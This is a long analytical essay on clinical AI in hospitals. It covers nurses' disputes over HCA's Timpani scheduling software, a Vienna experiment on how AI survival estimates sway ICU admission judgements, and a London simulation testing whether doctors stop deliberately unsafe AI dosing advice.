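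HCA's managers used to spend 10 to 20 hours a month making a schedule, and with Timpani they spend one. The time saved is a real benefit, but the shorter process also limits how closely they can review the schedule. In a hypothetical ICU with 40 nurses who each work three shifts a week, a 30-day schedule has about 510 assignments, so a manager who spent the whole hour checking them would have about seven seconds for each. She could instead look only for nights that seem to have too few nurses, but she would judge that against the expected number of patients, which the software also supplies.

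Some of Palantir's other hospital software comes closer to allocating beds. AFSC's list includes Hospital 360, which predicts patient numbers and recommends transfers. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, reports that a Palantir executive claimed the company's software was managing 21% of American hospital beds by August 2024. "Managing" could mean anything from showing that a bed is free to recommending who should get it, so the figure is not evidence that the software allocates that many beds.

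### What 16 nurses said about it

Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, examined Timpani for the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry. They held eight focus groups with a total of 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June 2026, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, and the study gives them pseudonyms.

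According to El Financiero, nurses said that Timpani had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored their requests for days off and, in one case, left an ICU shift seriously short of staff. Only the last complaint directly concerns the allocation of intensive care. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the forecast may have been too low, nurses may have called in sick, or the hospital may not have had enough nurses to fill the shift.

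A psychiatric nurse from Missouri, whom the study calls Luke, made the most specific claim about who decides. He said that nobody at his hospital can change the schedules Timpani publishes, and that a team in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters, controls them and can be reached only through the app. Wells and Park open their study with a similar story about a nurse called Susan, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the schedule and then works the shift she had asked not to work. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story is not a second case.

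National Nurses United makes the same claim about HCA as a whole, saying that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions.

HCA disputes this. It says nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override the schedules when patient care requires it. It also says its roughly 100,000 nurses get 98% of their shift preferences over millions of shifts a year. HCA has previously credited the software with saving nursing leaders hundreds of hours, and it says comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the software's effect.

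HCA is right about the sample. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. The nurses also came from a union that was already campaigning against Palantir. The AI Now Institute had its own concerns too. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's research as "action-oriented" and lists worker dignity among its subjects. Wells defends the method by pointing out that independent research on these tools is scarce. That is a good reason to do the interviews, but it doesn't make them representative.

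Even a sample of 16 can test HCA's general claim about its hospitals, because a single hospital where no local manager can change the schedule would show that the claim is too broad. But Luke may not know whether local managers can do this, since a bedside nurse can reliably report what happened to his own requests but not what his manager's login allows.

Luke and HCA may also both be right. HCA says its leaders can step in when patient care requires it. Patient care doesn't require giving a nurse Saturday off for a wedding, so her request might go to Nashville, while a request for more ICU staff stays with the local manager. Or the local manager may have the power to change a schedule but not realize it, or have a budget that discourages her from using it.

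The 98% figure does not settle the matter either. If accurate, it is a good result, and many handmade schedules probably do worse. But 2% of two million preferences would be 40,000 unmet requests, so nurses in focus groups could still truthfully describe many of them. The figure also measures whether nurses work when they want to, so an ICU could meet every preference and still be one nurse short on a given night.

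### Whether Timpani has reduced staffing

On 2 December 2026, HCA nurses protested in Tampa, where Palantir has an office, to demand that HCA end its contracts with the company. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, from which the union concluded that the software makes nurses more likely to work shifts with too few staff or the wrong mix of skills for the patients. By contrast, HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) credits Timpani with ensuring the right mix of experience on each shift.

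Amanda Hollingshead, who works in an HCA emergency department in Sarasota, told WUSF that her department now starts the day with fewer staff. She said the software then creates partial shifts for agency nurses at times when the department doesn't need them, and leaves gaps when it gets busy. She also said that patients wait longer for laboratory tests, medication and assessments, and that nurses push back a lot and tell the hospital the staffing is unsafe. Palantir did not comment on the protest, but it has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths.

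Hollingshead's account is useful because a hospital could check it. Its records of patient arrivals and nurses' shifts would show whether the gaps fell in the busy hours. The survey is harder to use because it recorded nurses' opinions of the software, and nurses who were angry about their schedules were probably more likely to answer it.

The union also had a reason to press its case in December. It represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities, and 18 of those facilities were starting contract negotiations, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). Marissa Lee, a labour and delivery nurse who leads the union's organising committee, told WGCU that the app was reducing staffing and "incorrectly disciplining nurses". Most hospitals that use Timpani are not among those 20, and nurses there may have had better or worse experiences.

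HCA's staff were complaining about short staffing before Timpani. SEIU's *New national survey of nurses and healthcare workers at HCA hospitals* (2022) covered more than 1,500 HCA workers during the Omicron winter, a year before HCA and Palantir began their project. Nearly 80% said short staffing was jeopardising patient care. SEIU is also a union, so the same caution applies, but the survey makes it hard to blame today's shortages on the software alone.

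HCA's gradual rollout would allow a much better test, because some hospitals got Timpani in 2023 and others not until years later. Anyone with HCA's records could compare nurses per patient before and after each hospital switched, using the hospitals that had not yet switched as a control group. The union would have a strong case if staffing fell only at hospitals that had switched. If it fell everywhere, or nowhere, the complaint would really be about HCA's budget.

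The bigger disagreement may be about the budget. Wells and Park reject the idea that the United States is short of nurses, pointing to more than 7 million licensed ones, and blame understaffing on hospitals' cost-cutting. Not every licensed nurse is willing to work nights in an ICU, so the figure is weaker evidence than they suggest. But scheduling software can only distribute the nurses a hospital is willing and able to pay, so even a perfect schedule cannot fix understaffing if the cause is HCA's budget.

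### The union's wider campaign

National Nurses United objects to much more than Timpani. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful opponents of AI among American unions, most of which ask for a say in how employers introduce the technology. The union does not rule out that AI could help nurses. Cathy Kennedy, one of its presidents, traces its suspicion to the electronic health records that Kaiser Permanente, a Californian hospital group, introduced in 2004. Hospitals came to use such systems to decide matters that staff would otherwise decide, including when to discharge patients and how many nurses a ward needs.

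In 2024, National Nurses United called for an immediate pause on new AI in health care. It wants hospitals to hire more nurses and a federal law limiting the number of patients per nurse. It also backs bills that would protect nurses who override AI. It opposes Palantir partly because of the company's work for American immigration agencies, which is unrelated to nurse scheduling.

In 2024, National Nurses United announced contracts that give nurses a say in how HCA introduces technology such as AI. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals got such protections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, though a speaker quoted there complained that hospitals don't always tell nurses about new systems as they are supposed to. A right to discuss software before it arrives does not let a nurse override it when her shift is a nurse short.

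### Alerts and acuity scores at other hospitals

Nurses elsewhere have described similar trouble with clinical software, mostly over treatment and alerts rather than allocation. Their accounts still show what can happen when a nurse disagrees with the software's output and someone more senior has to decide.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute between Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, and the charge nurse supervising his shift. Hart was helping in an emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to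 do it anyway. He refused, and a doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. In the version that Euronews (2025) published, the doctor also changed the plan, but to a slow infusion of fluids.

Neither account mentions a rule requiring Hart to get a doctor's approval. The hospital says that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. The software only raised a flag, but the protocol required staff to act on it and the charge nurse ordered Hart to do so, so by the time he disagreed he was defying his supervisor. The charge nurse had the power to stop the treatment, but she insisted on it. If the doctor had been in another room, Hart would have had to keep refusing or give in.

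Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, has less freedom to refuse. He estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess the patient every time. That policy is easy to defend if half of the alerts are real, but it means nurses have to leave patients they already know to be at high risk. Even a simple alert therefore allocates nurses' time. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors its systems.

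Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had more success. In 2023 the hospital tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts too vague to act on. The union's contract had let her request a formal discussion with management before the launch, but she felt management saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much sooner than the sensor did, while UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

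A neurology ICU nurse told Coda Story about a case closer to allocation. Nurses in the unit used to rate their own patients' acuity, meaning how much care each one needed. The hospital replaced their ratings with an AI score calculated from patients' charts and announced the change by email. A patient might score 240, but nobody had told the nurses what counted as high or low. Under the old system, a nurse could use a rating to argue that a patient was too sick for her to look after anyone else at the same time. She couldn't do that with a score she didn't understand. A formal override right would not have helped much, because she would still have had no way to tell whether a score was too low.

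In the survey for *Risky Business*, by the union National Nurses United, about half of the nurses said their hospitals used algorithms to rate acuity. About two-thirds said the computer's rating did not match their own assessment, and 29% said they could not override it. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to predict complications, outcomes or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024).

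A union that opposes how hospitals use AI surveyed its own members, so the true shares could well be lower. The mismatch doesn't show that the nurses were right, since nobody compared the two ratings with how the patients did. "Could not override" may cover both locked fields and fields that only a manager can edit. Even so, the figures suggest that most nurses did not feel unable to override the software.

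### Which human is in the loop

According to HCA, the nursing leader decides. If a manager reviews each schedule and can change it, she is a human in the loop. Bedside nurses can only ask for changes, so they are not in the loop and have no override right over Timpani.

There is a good case for that arrangement, because a manager who can see the whole hospital is better placed to move nurses around than any one nurse is. An extra nurse for the ICU has to come from somewhere, perhaps from a surgical ward that is also short. The ICU nurse knows her own patients but may know nothing about the ward's, and she has a personal interest in how hard her shift will be. Pandemic plans used triage officers for much the same reason.

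The weak point is that the manager approves the schedule before anyone knows how sick the patients will be. Suppose Timpani forecasts eight patients for an ICU on a night next month and schedules five nurses, and the manager reasonably approves this. Eight patients are there that night, as predicted, but four are sick enough to need a nurse each. The other four can share two nurses, so the unit needs six nurses and has five. If no nurse takes more than two patients, only two of the four sickest can have a nurse to themselves.

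Somebody now has to choose those two. If a manager on duty can call in a sixth nurse, the loop works as HCA describes. If the only route is a message through an app to a team in another state, the nurses on the unit will choose, because the patients can't wait. The schedule will have forced them to make an allocation decision between intensive care patients. The manager's approval a month earlier didn't prevent this, since nobody could have known then how sick those eight people would be.

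A manager's power to change the schedule can also be limited. If someone at headquarters sets the number of nurses per patient, she may be able to replace one nurse with another but not add a sixth. HCA's statement that leaders can override schedules would still be true, but that power would not help the patients who have to share a nurse. Bienefeld and colleagues warned against making clinicians accountable for systems they cannot control, and a nurse with too many patients is in that position whether the staffing level came from an algorithm or a spreadsheet.

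HCA could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how often local managers change Timpani's schedules, how often they add a nurse, and how long a unit waits for an answer. It would also have to publish the requests that managers or the Nashville team turned down, because few changes could mean either that the schedules are good or that nurses have learned not to ask for changes.

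## The Vienna experiment: AI survival estimates and ICU admission

The dispute at HCA rests mostly on testimony, because nobody outside the company knows how often managers change what the software proposes. An experiment can record what people think before and after they see the software's output. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did this with 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna. It tested allocation itself, since the doctors had to decide who would get intensive care in a pandemic shortage, but no real patient's treatment depended on their answers.

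Each doctor reviewed the paper records of 59 real patients who had been critically ill on an ordinary ward. For each patient, the doctor read the record and estimated the chance of survival if the patient were admitted to the ICU. The doctor then saw a survival probability from what the researchers described as an AI system, returned to the record and gave a second estimate. Finally, the doctor chose between intensive care and palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. All 32 doctors finished, giving 1,888 sets of answers.

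The researchers told the doctors that they were using two independent AI systems, only one of which explained its results. In fact, both "systems" gave the same predetermined number for each patient, calculated with a formula based on the 4C score, a tool for predicting deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19. The researchers randomly chose whether a doctor saw the number alone or with an explanation, so they could attribute any difference in influence to the explanation.

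### A third of the way to the advice

Weight on advice is the usual measure of such influence. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then travels:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 48% chance of survival, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 52%. The weight is (48 − 52) / (48 − 60), or 0.33. It would be 0 if the doctor stayed at 48% and 1 if the doctor adopted the AI's 60%. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the AI's, so the researchers left out 72 such cases.

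The median weight was 0.33, and the median shift was 4 percentage points, but few of the doctors' answers moved a third of the way to the AI's estimate. The doctors tended either to ignore the estimate or to move about halfway towards it. The weight was 0 in 30% of cases, and the median in the rest was 0.5. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that American critical care physicians also adapted AI advice on sepsis treatment.

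Laxar and colleagues counted every negative weight as 0, so a doctor who moved away from the advice looks the same as one who did not move. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, allowed weights down to −1, which kept the two cases distinct. Counting negative weights as 0 can make the average weight positive even if nobody uses the advice. People often give a slightly different answer the second time they are asked, and if half of those random changes go towards the advice, they raise the average while the other half count as 0. Random changes can't explain the Vienna result, though, because they would put at most half of the weights above 0, and about 70% were.

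Some of the movement may still have come from reading the record twice. A doctor who missed a bad kidney result at first might notice it on rereading, and would then move towards the estimate of a formula that had already included it. A control group that reread the records without advice would have settled this, but the experiment had none.

### Low trust, ordinary influence

When asked afterwards how much they trusted the software, the doctors gave a median of 4 out of 10. Laxar and colleagues find it notable that doctors with so little trust changed their estimates so much. The change is less surprising given the results of *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested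 high quality. The Vienna doctors moved 34% of the way on average, so they treated the software roughly as people treat an adviser they have reason to think is poor. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' scepticism to cancel out a bad prediction.

The doctors were fairly good at judging how much the software had affected them. The influence they reported had a correlation of 0.81 with their weights. They were worse at recognising that the supposed machine learning model was a medical score. On average, they rated the influence of the "machine learning model" at 5.7 out of 10 and that of calculated medical scores at only 3.8. They rated patient age highest, at 8.9.

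The researchers also expected doctors to rely more on the software as they tired. They gave each participant four binders of records and a four-hour limit, and repeatedly reminded them of the limit. The median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first to 152 for the last, but the weight doctors gave the advice did not change. This is only slightly reassuring, because the typical doctor finished an hour early, and doctors who are really short of time might behave differently. Specialists gave the advice a lower median weight than doctors in training did (0.25 against 0.37), but with only 11 specialists the difference was not statistically significant.

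### An explanation made of random values

The explanation was a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the prediction, with dots showing how important each one was. Some factors were real and others were fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random, so doctors could not learn from the chart why the patient had received this prediction.

The chart made no significant difference to how much weight doctors gave the advice. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the chart had no effect. Laxar and colleagues had expected explanations to make the advice more influential. They recruited enough doctors to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a smaller one.

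Explanations may still matter. Some doctors questioned items on the chart afterwards, and the researchers suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice. The chart may have impressed some doctors and put others off, or they may not have had time to study it. An explanation that makes sense to doctors could be more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas rather than ICU cases, AI recommendations with written reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. A more persuasive explanation is not necessarily more useful, and a simulation in London tested whether explanations help doctors reject unsafe treatment advice.

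In February 2023, 8 to 14 months after the doctors' sessions, the researchers asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who could remember gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system whose explanation was a random chart and 4 to the one without a chart, yet the doctors had not followed the first system more than the second. A hospital that chose between two products by asking its staff which they trusted could therefore pick one because of a meaningless chart.

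### From 48% to 52%

A shift of four points sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on where the patient starts, because the doctors' second estimates strongly predicted whom they admitted. Laxar and colleagues fitted a curve to those decisions. The chance of admission was 5% for a patient with an estimated survival of 30.4%, 50% at 50.6%, and 95% at 70.8%. Those three points correspond to

chance of admission = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.146 × (s − 50.6)))

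where *s* is the doctor's second estimate in per cent. Each extra point of estimated survival multiplies the odds of admission by about 1.16.

The table applies the curve to four hypothetical patients. In each case the doctor starts 12 points from the software's estimate and moves a third of the way toward it.

| First estimate | Software's number | Second estimate | Chance of admission at first estimate | Chance of admission at second estimate |
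|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| 48% | 60% | 52% | 41% | 55% |
| 52% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 41% |
| 80% | 92% | 84% | 99% | 99% |

The advice hardly changes the chance of admission for the patients with estimated survival of 20% and 80%. For the patient at 48%, it raises the chance from about 41% to about 55%, and for the patient at 52%, it lowers the chance by the same amount. The effect is larger if the doctor takes the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's. The survival estimate for the patient at 48% then rises to 54%, and the chance of admission rises to 62%.

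These figures are illustrations calculated from a fitted curve, not results observed in the experiment. The doctors made only one admission decision per patient, after the advice, so nobody knows what they would have decided before it. The curve also pools doctors with different standards, and the calculation assumes that a doctor who changes their estimate to 52% after the advice makes the same decision as one who estimated 52% unaided. That seems plausible, but a doctor might remember their first estimate and stick to the decision it implied.

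Borderline patients are also the ones for whom doctors most want help. Chacko and colleagues, whose survey found wide disagreement among senior doctors in the West Midlands, recommend aiming decision support at ambiguous admissions rather than clear ones. This makes sense, since doctors don't need software for clear cases. But in ambiguous cases, a difference of a few points in the survival estimate can change the outcome, and doctors are least likely to recognise a wrong estimate.

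### Influence that leaves no override

Suppose a doctor who estimates a patient's chance of survival at 48% plans to refuse admission, then sees the AI's estimate of 60%, moves to 52% and admits the patient. The hospital's records would show a predicted survival of 60% and an admission. The doctor neither overrode the software nor accepted a recommendation, because it gave a probability and did not propose admission. The record would be equally unremarkable if a doctor moved from 52% to 48% after seeing the AI's estimate and chose palliative care, even though the patient may have been refused a bed because of that estimate.

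Laxar and colleagues could detect the AI's influence only because they made each doctor commit to an estimate before seeing the advice. If a hospital's software displays its prediction as soon as someone opens the chart, there is no first estimate to compare with. An override rate of zero could then mean that the doctors agreed with the software independently, or that it changed their minds. An override can also hide the software's influence. A doctor who sees a prediction of 60%, raises their survival estimate from 30% to 45% and still refuses the patient seems to have disregarded the advice, but has moved halfway towards it.

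Intensive care doctors sometimes see a purely informative AI tool as a safe compromise. Sauvage, Guillon and Mamzer interviewed ten French intensivists about AI for ICU admission, and found that they hoped it would counteract their biases but feared losing the human side of the decision. The researchers conclude that AI probably has a role, as long as everyone acknowledges its limits as a "purely informative statistical tool". The Vienna software was such a tool, and doctors were completely free to disregard it, but about 70% of their estimates still moved towards it. An override right therefore only protects doctors who still disagree with the system after seeing its estimate.

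The Vienna doctors who settled on a figure between their own estimate and the AI's may have been acting sensibly. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that optimally combining advice with one's own judgement beats delegating the decision, even to a more accurate adviser. If a doctor and a formula make independent errors of similar size, the average of their estimates will typically be about 30% closer to the truth than either one. Laxar and colleagues did not report whether the doctors' second estimates were more accurate than their first, so the experiment shows how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it helped them.

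The doctors estimated each patient's chance of survival with intensive care but not how the patient would do without it, so even accurate estimates would not have shown the researchers which admission decisions were correct.

### An ICU with no stated number of beds

The researchers told the doctors that resources were limited but not how many beds there were, so a doctor could have admitted all 59 patients or none. The experiment therefore tested how doctors judged whether each patient was sick enough, and likely enough to survive, to deserve a bed. The doctors didn't have to choose between two patients for the same bed.

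The difference affects which software errors are dangerous. If a system overestimated every patient's chance of survival by the same amount, doctors like those in Vienna would admit more people. In a full unit with one free bed, the same error would barely matter, because the patients' ranking would not change. An error that favoured one group over another would matter a great deal there, which is why the University of Pittsburgh worried about a score that overestimated Black patients' risk of dying.

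The doctors were also all volunteers from one department of one large hospital. They worked from paper records and could not examine the patient, talk to the family or debate the case with a colleague. However, 24 of the 32 had taken part in real triage decisions.

### Later tests of AI advice on allocation

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment with intensive care doctors and a fixed number of beds or ventilators. The nearest equivalent is *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 people with no medical background played a hospital doctor in a simulated pandemic. They had three ICU beds, six ward beds and 16 patients per round. The researchers ran this experiment in February 2021, before the Vienna study, but published the results after it.

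Participants first worked alone, then tried three arrangements in random order: taking advice from an AI, dividing the patients with it, and instructing it before it made every decision. More simulated patients survived when people took advice or shared the work than when the AI made every decision. Some participants had learned to keep an ICU bed free for a sicker patient who might arrive later, but the AI could not adapt to such changes of plan. The result may therefore show only that this AI was too simple. The survival figures also came from a model of patients' health that the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

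Participants reported a lighter moral burden when the AI made all the decisions, but their sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The researchers suspect that some people answered the questions about control by judging whether the outcome was good. As with trust in the Vienna experiment, how people feel about a system is a poor guide to who is making the decisions.

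One team has tested predictions in actual use, in an emergency department treating people with dangerously high blood sugar. *Using artificial intelligence to predict adverse outcomes in emergency department patients* found no significant difference in ICU admissions or deaths between patients whose doctors had the AI's predictions and those whose doctors did not. The predictions may have had no effect or, as the study's authors acknowledge, the study may have been too small to detect one. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out: if the advice gets one borderline patient admitted and another refused, as in the middle two rows of the table above, the number of admissions stays the same.

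Other recent work does not report whether AI changes doctors' decisions. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with doctors at an Istanbul ICU, but the doctors never saw the models' answers. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes a tool for decisions about continuing or withdrawing life support, built from the choices of 36 intensive care doctors in 25 hypothetical cases. The tool shows a doctor what those colleagues would probably decide, but its developers have not yet reported how seeing this affects doctors' decisions.

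A tool like that could influence a doctor's values as well as their estimates. In an experiment on kidney allocation, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) gave participants a random assessment of their moral views and presented it as the work of an AI. Participants told that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with more years to live.

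## The London simulation: whether doctors stop unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous AI advice. The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ICU at Imperial College London and deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations dangerous. The Vienna experiment, which measured how far doctors moved towards a survival estimate, could not show whether they notice dangerous advice because every estimate came from the same ordinary risk formula. The London recommendations were drug doses for patients with sepsis, so the study is evidence about treatment advice, not about who gets a bed.

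### Six patients and one question

Each doctor did a ward round of six patients. The room had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher who played the nurse and gave only standard answers. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor answered the same questions again.

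The AI system was fictional, and the researchers wrote its recommendations themselves. They told the doctors that it had done well on past patients' data but had not yet been evaluated prospectively. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments. For example, one unsafe recommendation would have sharply raised the vasopressor dose of a patient who already had high blood pressure and whose infected heart valves were leaking. The first recommendation was always safe, to give the doctors some initial trust in the system. In total there were 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

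The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. They had already asked how far the doctor agreed with the recommendation, but a doctor can prefer a different dose without thinking the AI's is dangerous.

The question put the doctor "on the loop", in Freyer and colleagues' term, except that a researcher asked her about every dose. The experiment therefore measured whether doctors recognise a dangerous dose when asked to judge it, which is easier than noticing one unprompted.

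### What the doctors stopped

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have let 13 unsafe doses through.

Doctors who stopped a safe dose, as happened 29% of the time, were not necessarily making a mistake. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. A doctor who stops a safe dose replaces it with her own, which is probably safe too. Stopping a sound recommendation about a bed would be more serious, because another patient would lose the bed.

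As in Vienna, doctors could override the advice and still be influenced by it. They changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had chosen, which left more room to move, and Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight on advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

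### Asking a senior

In about seven of the 13 trials in which a doctor let an unsafe dose through, the doctor had asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues count these as caught, which raises the share of unsafe recommendations stopped or escalated from 83% to 92%, though the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In their abstract, they describe the full 92% as "rejected", which is too generous because no senior doctor gave an opinion.

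Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, 36% after safe advice and 57% after unsafe advice. The rise to 57% suggests that unsafe advice made them uneasy. But the same figures imply that doctors who let an unsafe dose through asked for help no more often than doctors who stopped one (7 of 13 against about 36 of 63). Thirteen cases are very few, and the researchers noticed that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor who misses a dangerous recommendation will feel unsure about it.

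Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. When requests for help are also counted, the rates rise to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. The two groups did not differ significantly on either of these last two measures. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they can get senior advice.

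That seems sensible, but seniors in the simulation also missed about one in six errors. At night, a senior may hear about the case by phone, from a junior who has already accepted the dose. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

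For bed decisions, escalation has less to offer, since in Britain a consultant already makes them and may have nobody more senior to ask.

The nurse also applied pressure in the opposite direction, making up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind in one of each doctor's two unsafe cases. The attempts made no difference in 36 of 38 cases, but two junior doctors who had correctly stopped the advice then accepted it. If the 83% is based on the doctors' answers before these attempts, as the order of events suggests, they finally stopped 61 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 80%.

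The researchers think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this. It might have, but the nurse in the simulation had no authority over the doctors. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids, was arguing with his supervisor. Pressure from a consultant or manager could well change more minds than a script read by a colleague.

### Where the doctors looked

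All 38 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 19 produced usable data. Those 19 looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not look at the chart or the monitor any more than after safe advice, so there was no sign that they were checking the patient's data to find out what had gone wrong.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined the same 19 doctors more closely. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but they did not clearly look at them more when the advice was unsafe, which is when an explanation should be most useful. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

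Not rechecking the chart can be reasonable, because a doctor who has just seen that a patient's blood pressure is high already knows that a large dose of vasopressor is wrong. But it suggests that the doctors were probably comparing the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind. That method catches gross errors but would work badly if the dose were only moderately wrong or the doctor had misjudged the patient to begin with.

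### A thousand recommendations

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, and no hospital would keep a system like that. Suppose instead that 5% of a system's 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and that doctors stop safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in London. They would stop 83% of the 50 unsafe recommendations, or about 41 or 42, and let eight or nine through. They would also stop 29% of the 950 safe ones, or about 276. Only 13% of the roughly 317 stops would concern unsafe advice.

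If *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, then

override rate = 0.83*u* + 0.29(1 − *u*) = 0.29 + 0.54*u*

Most of the override rate therefore comes from doctors rejecting safe advice, unless the system is very bad.

| Unsafe share | Override rate | Share of stops that concern unsafe advice | Unsafe recommendations that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 3 |
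| 5% | 32% | 13% | 8 or 9 |
| 20% | 40% | 42% | 34 |
| 33%, as in the simulation | 47% | 59% | 57 |

When the share of unsafe advice quadruples from 5% to 20%, the override rate rises only from about 32% to about 40%. A manager could easily attribute that rise to a few new doctors who distrust the software.

The override rate is an even worse measure of whether doctors have stopped paying attention. Suppose 5% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors began stopping only half of those instead of 83%. The override rate would fall only from 32% to 30%, but the number of unsafe recommendations that got through would rise from eight or nine to 25 per 1,000 recommendations. Real logs of overridden drug and sepsis alerts have the same problem, and solving it requires finding out which overrides were right and which accepted recommendations were wrong.

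Requests for a senior opinion would be just as hard to interpret. At the London rates, doctors would make about 370 requests per 1,000 recommendations, and fewer than 30 would concern unsafe advice. In a ten-bed unit with a new recommendation for every patient every hour, a consultant would get nearly 90 requests a day. In practice, doctors would soon stop asking, and the safeguard would be lost.

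The real share of unsafe recommendations may be closer to 2%. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked the AI Clinician, a real sepsis system built by the Imperial group, on 984,269 data points from past intensive care patients. They defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to someone with high blood pressure. About 2.0% of the AI's choices met one of these definitions, compared with 2.2% of the doctors' choices.

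Both figures are rough, because they leave out every other kind of error and include some decisions that were probably reasonable. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors' supposedly unsafe decisions were to give little or no treatment for low blood pressure, which the doctors may have tolerated on purpose in patients who were otherwise fairly well. But if the figures are roughly right, about one in 50 of the recommendations a doctor sees would be unsafe. She would probably check them less carefully than the doctors in London, who saw unsafe recommendations a third of the time, so the 83% is likely to be too high for a real ward.

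### When the wrong answer looks plausible

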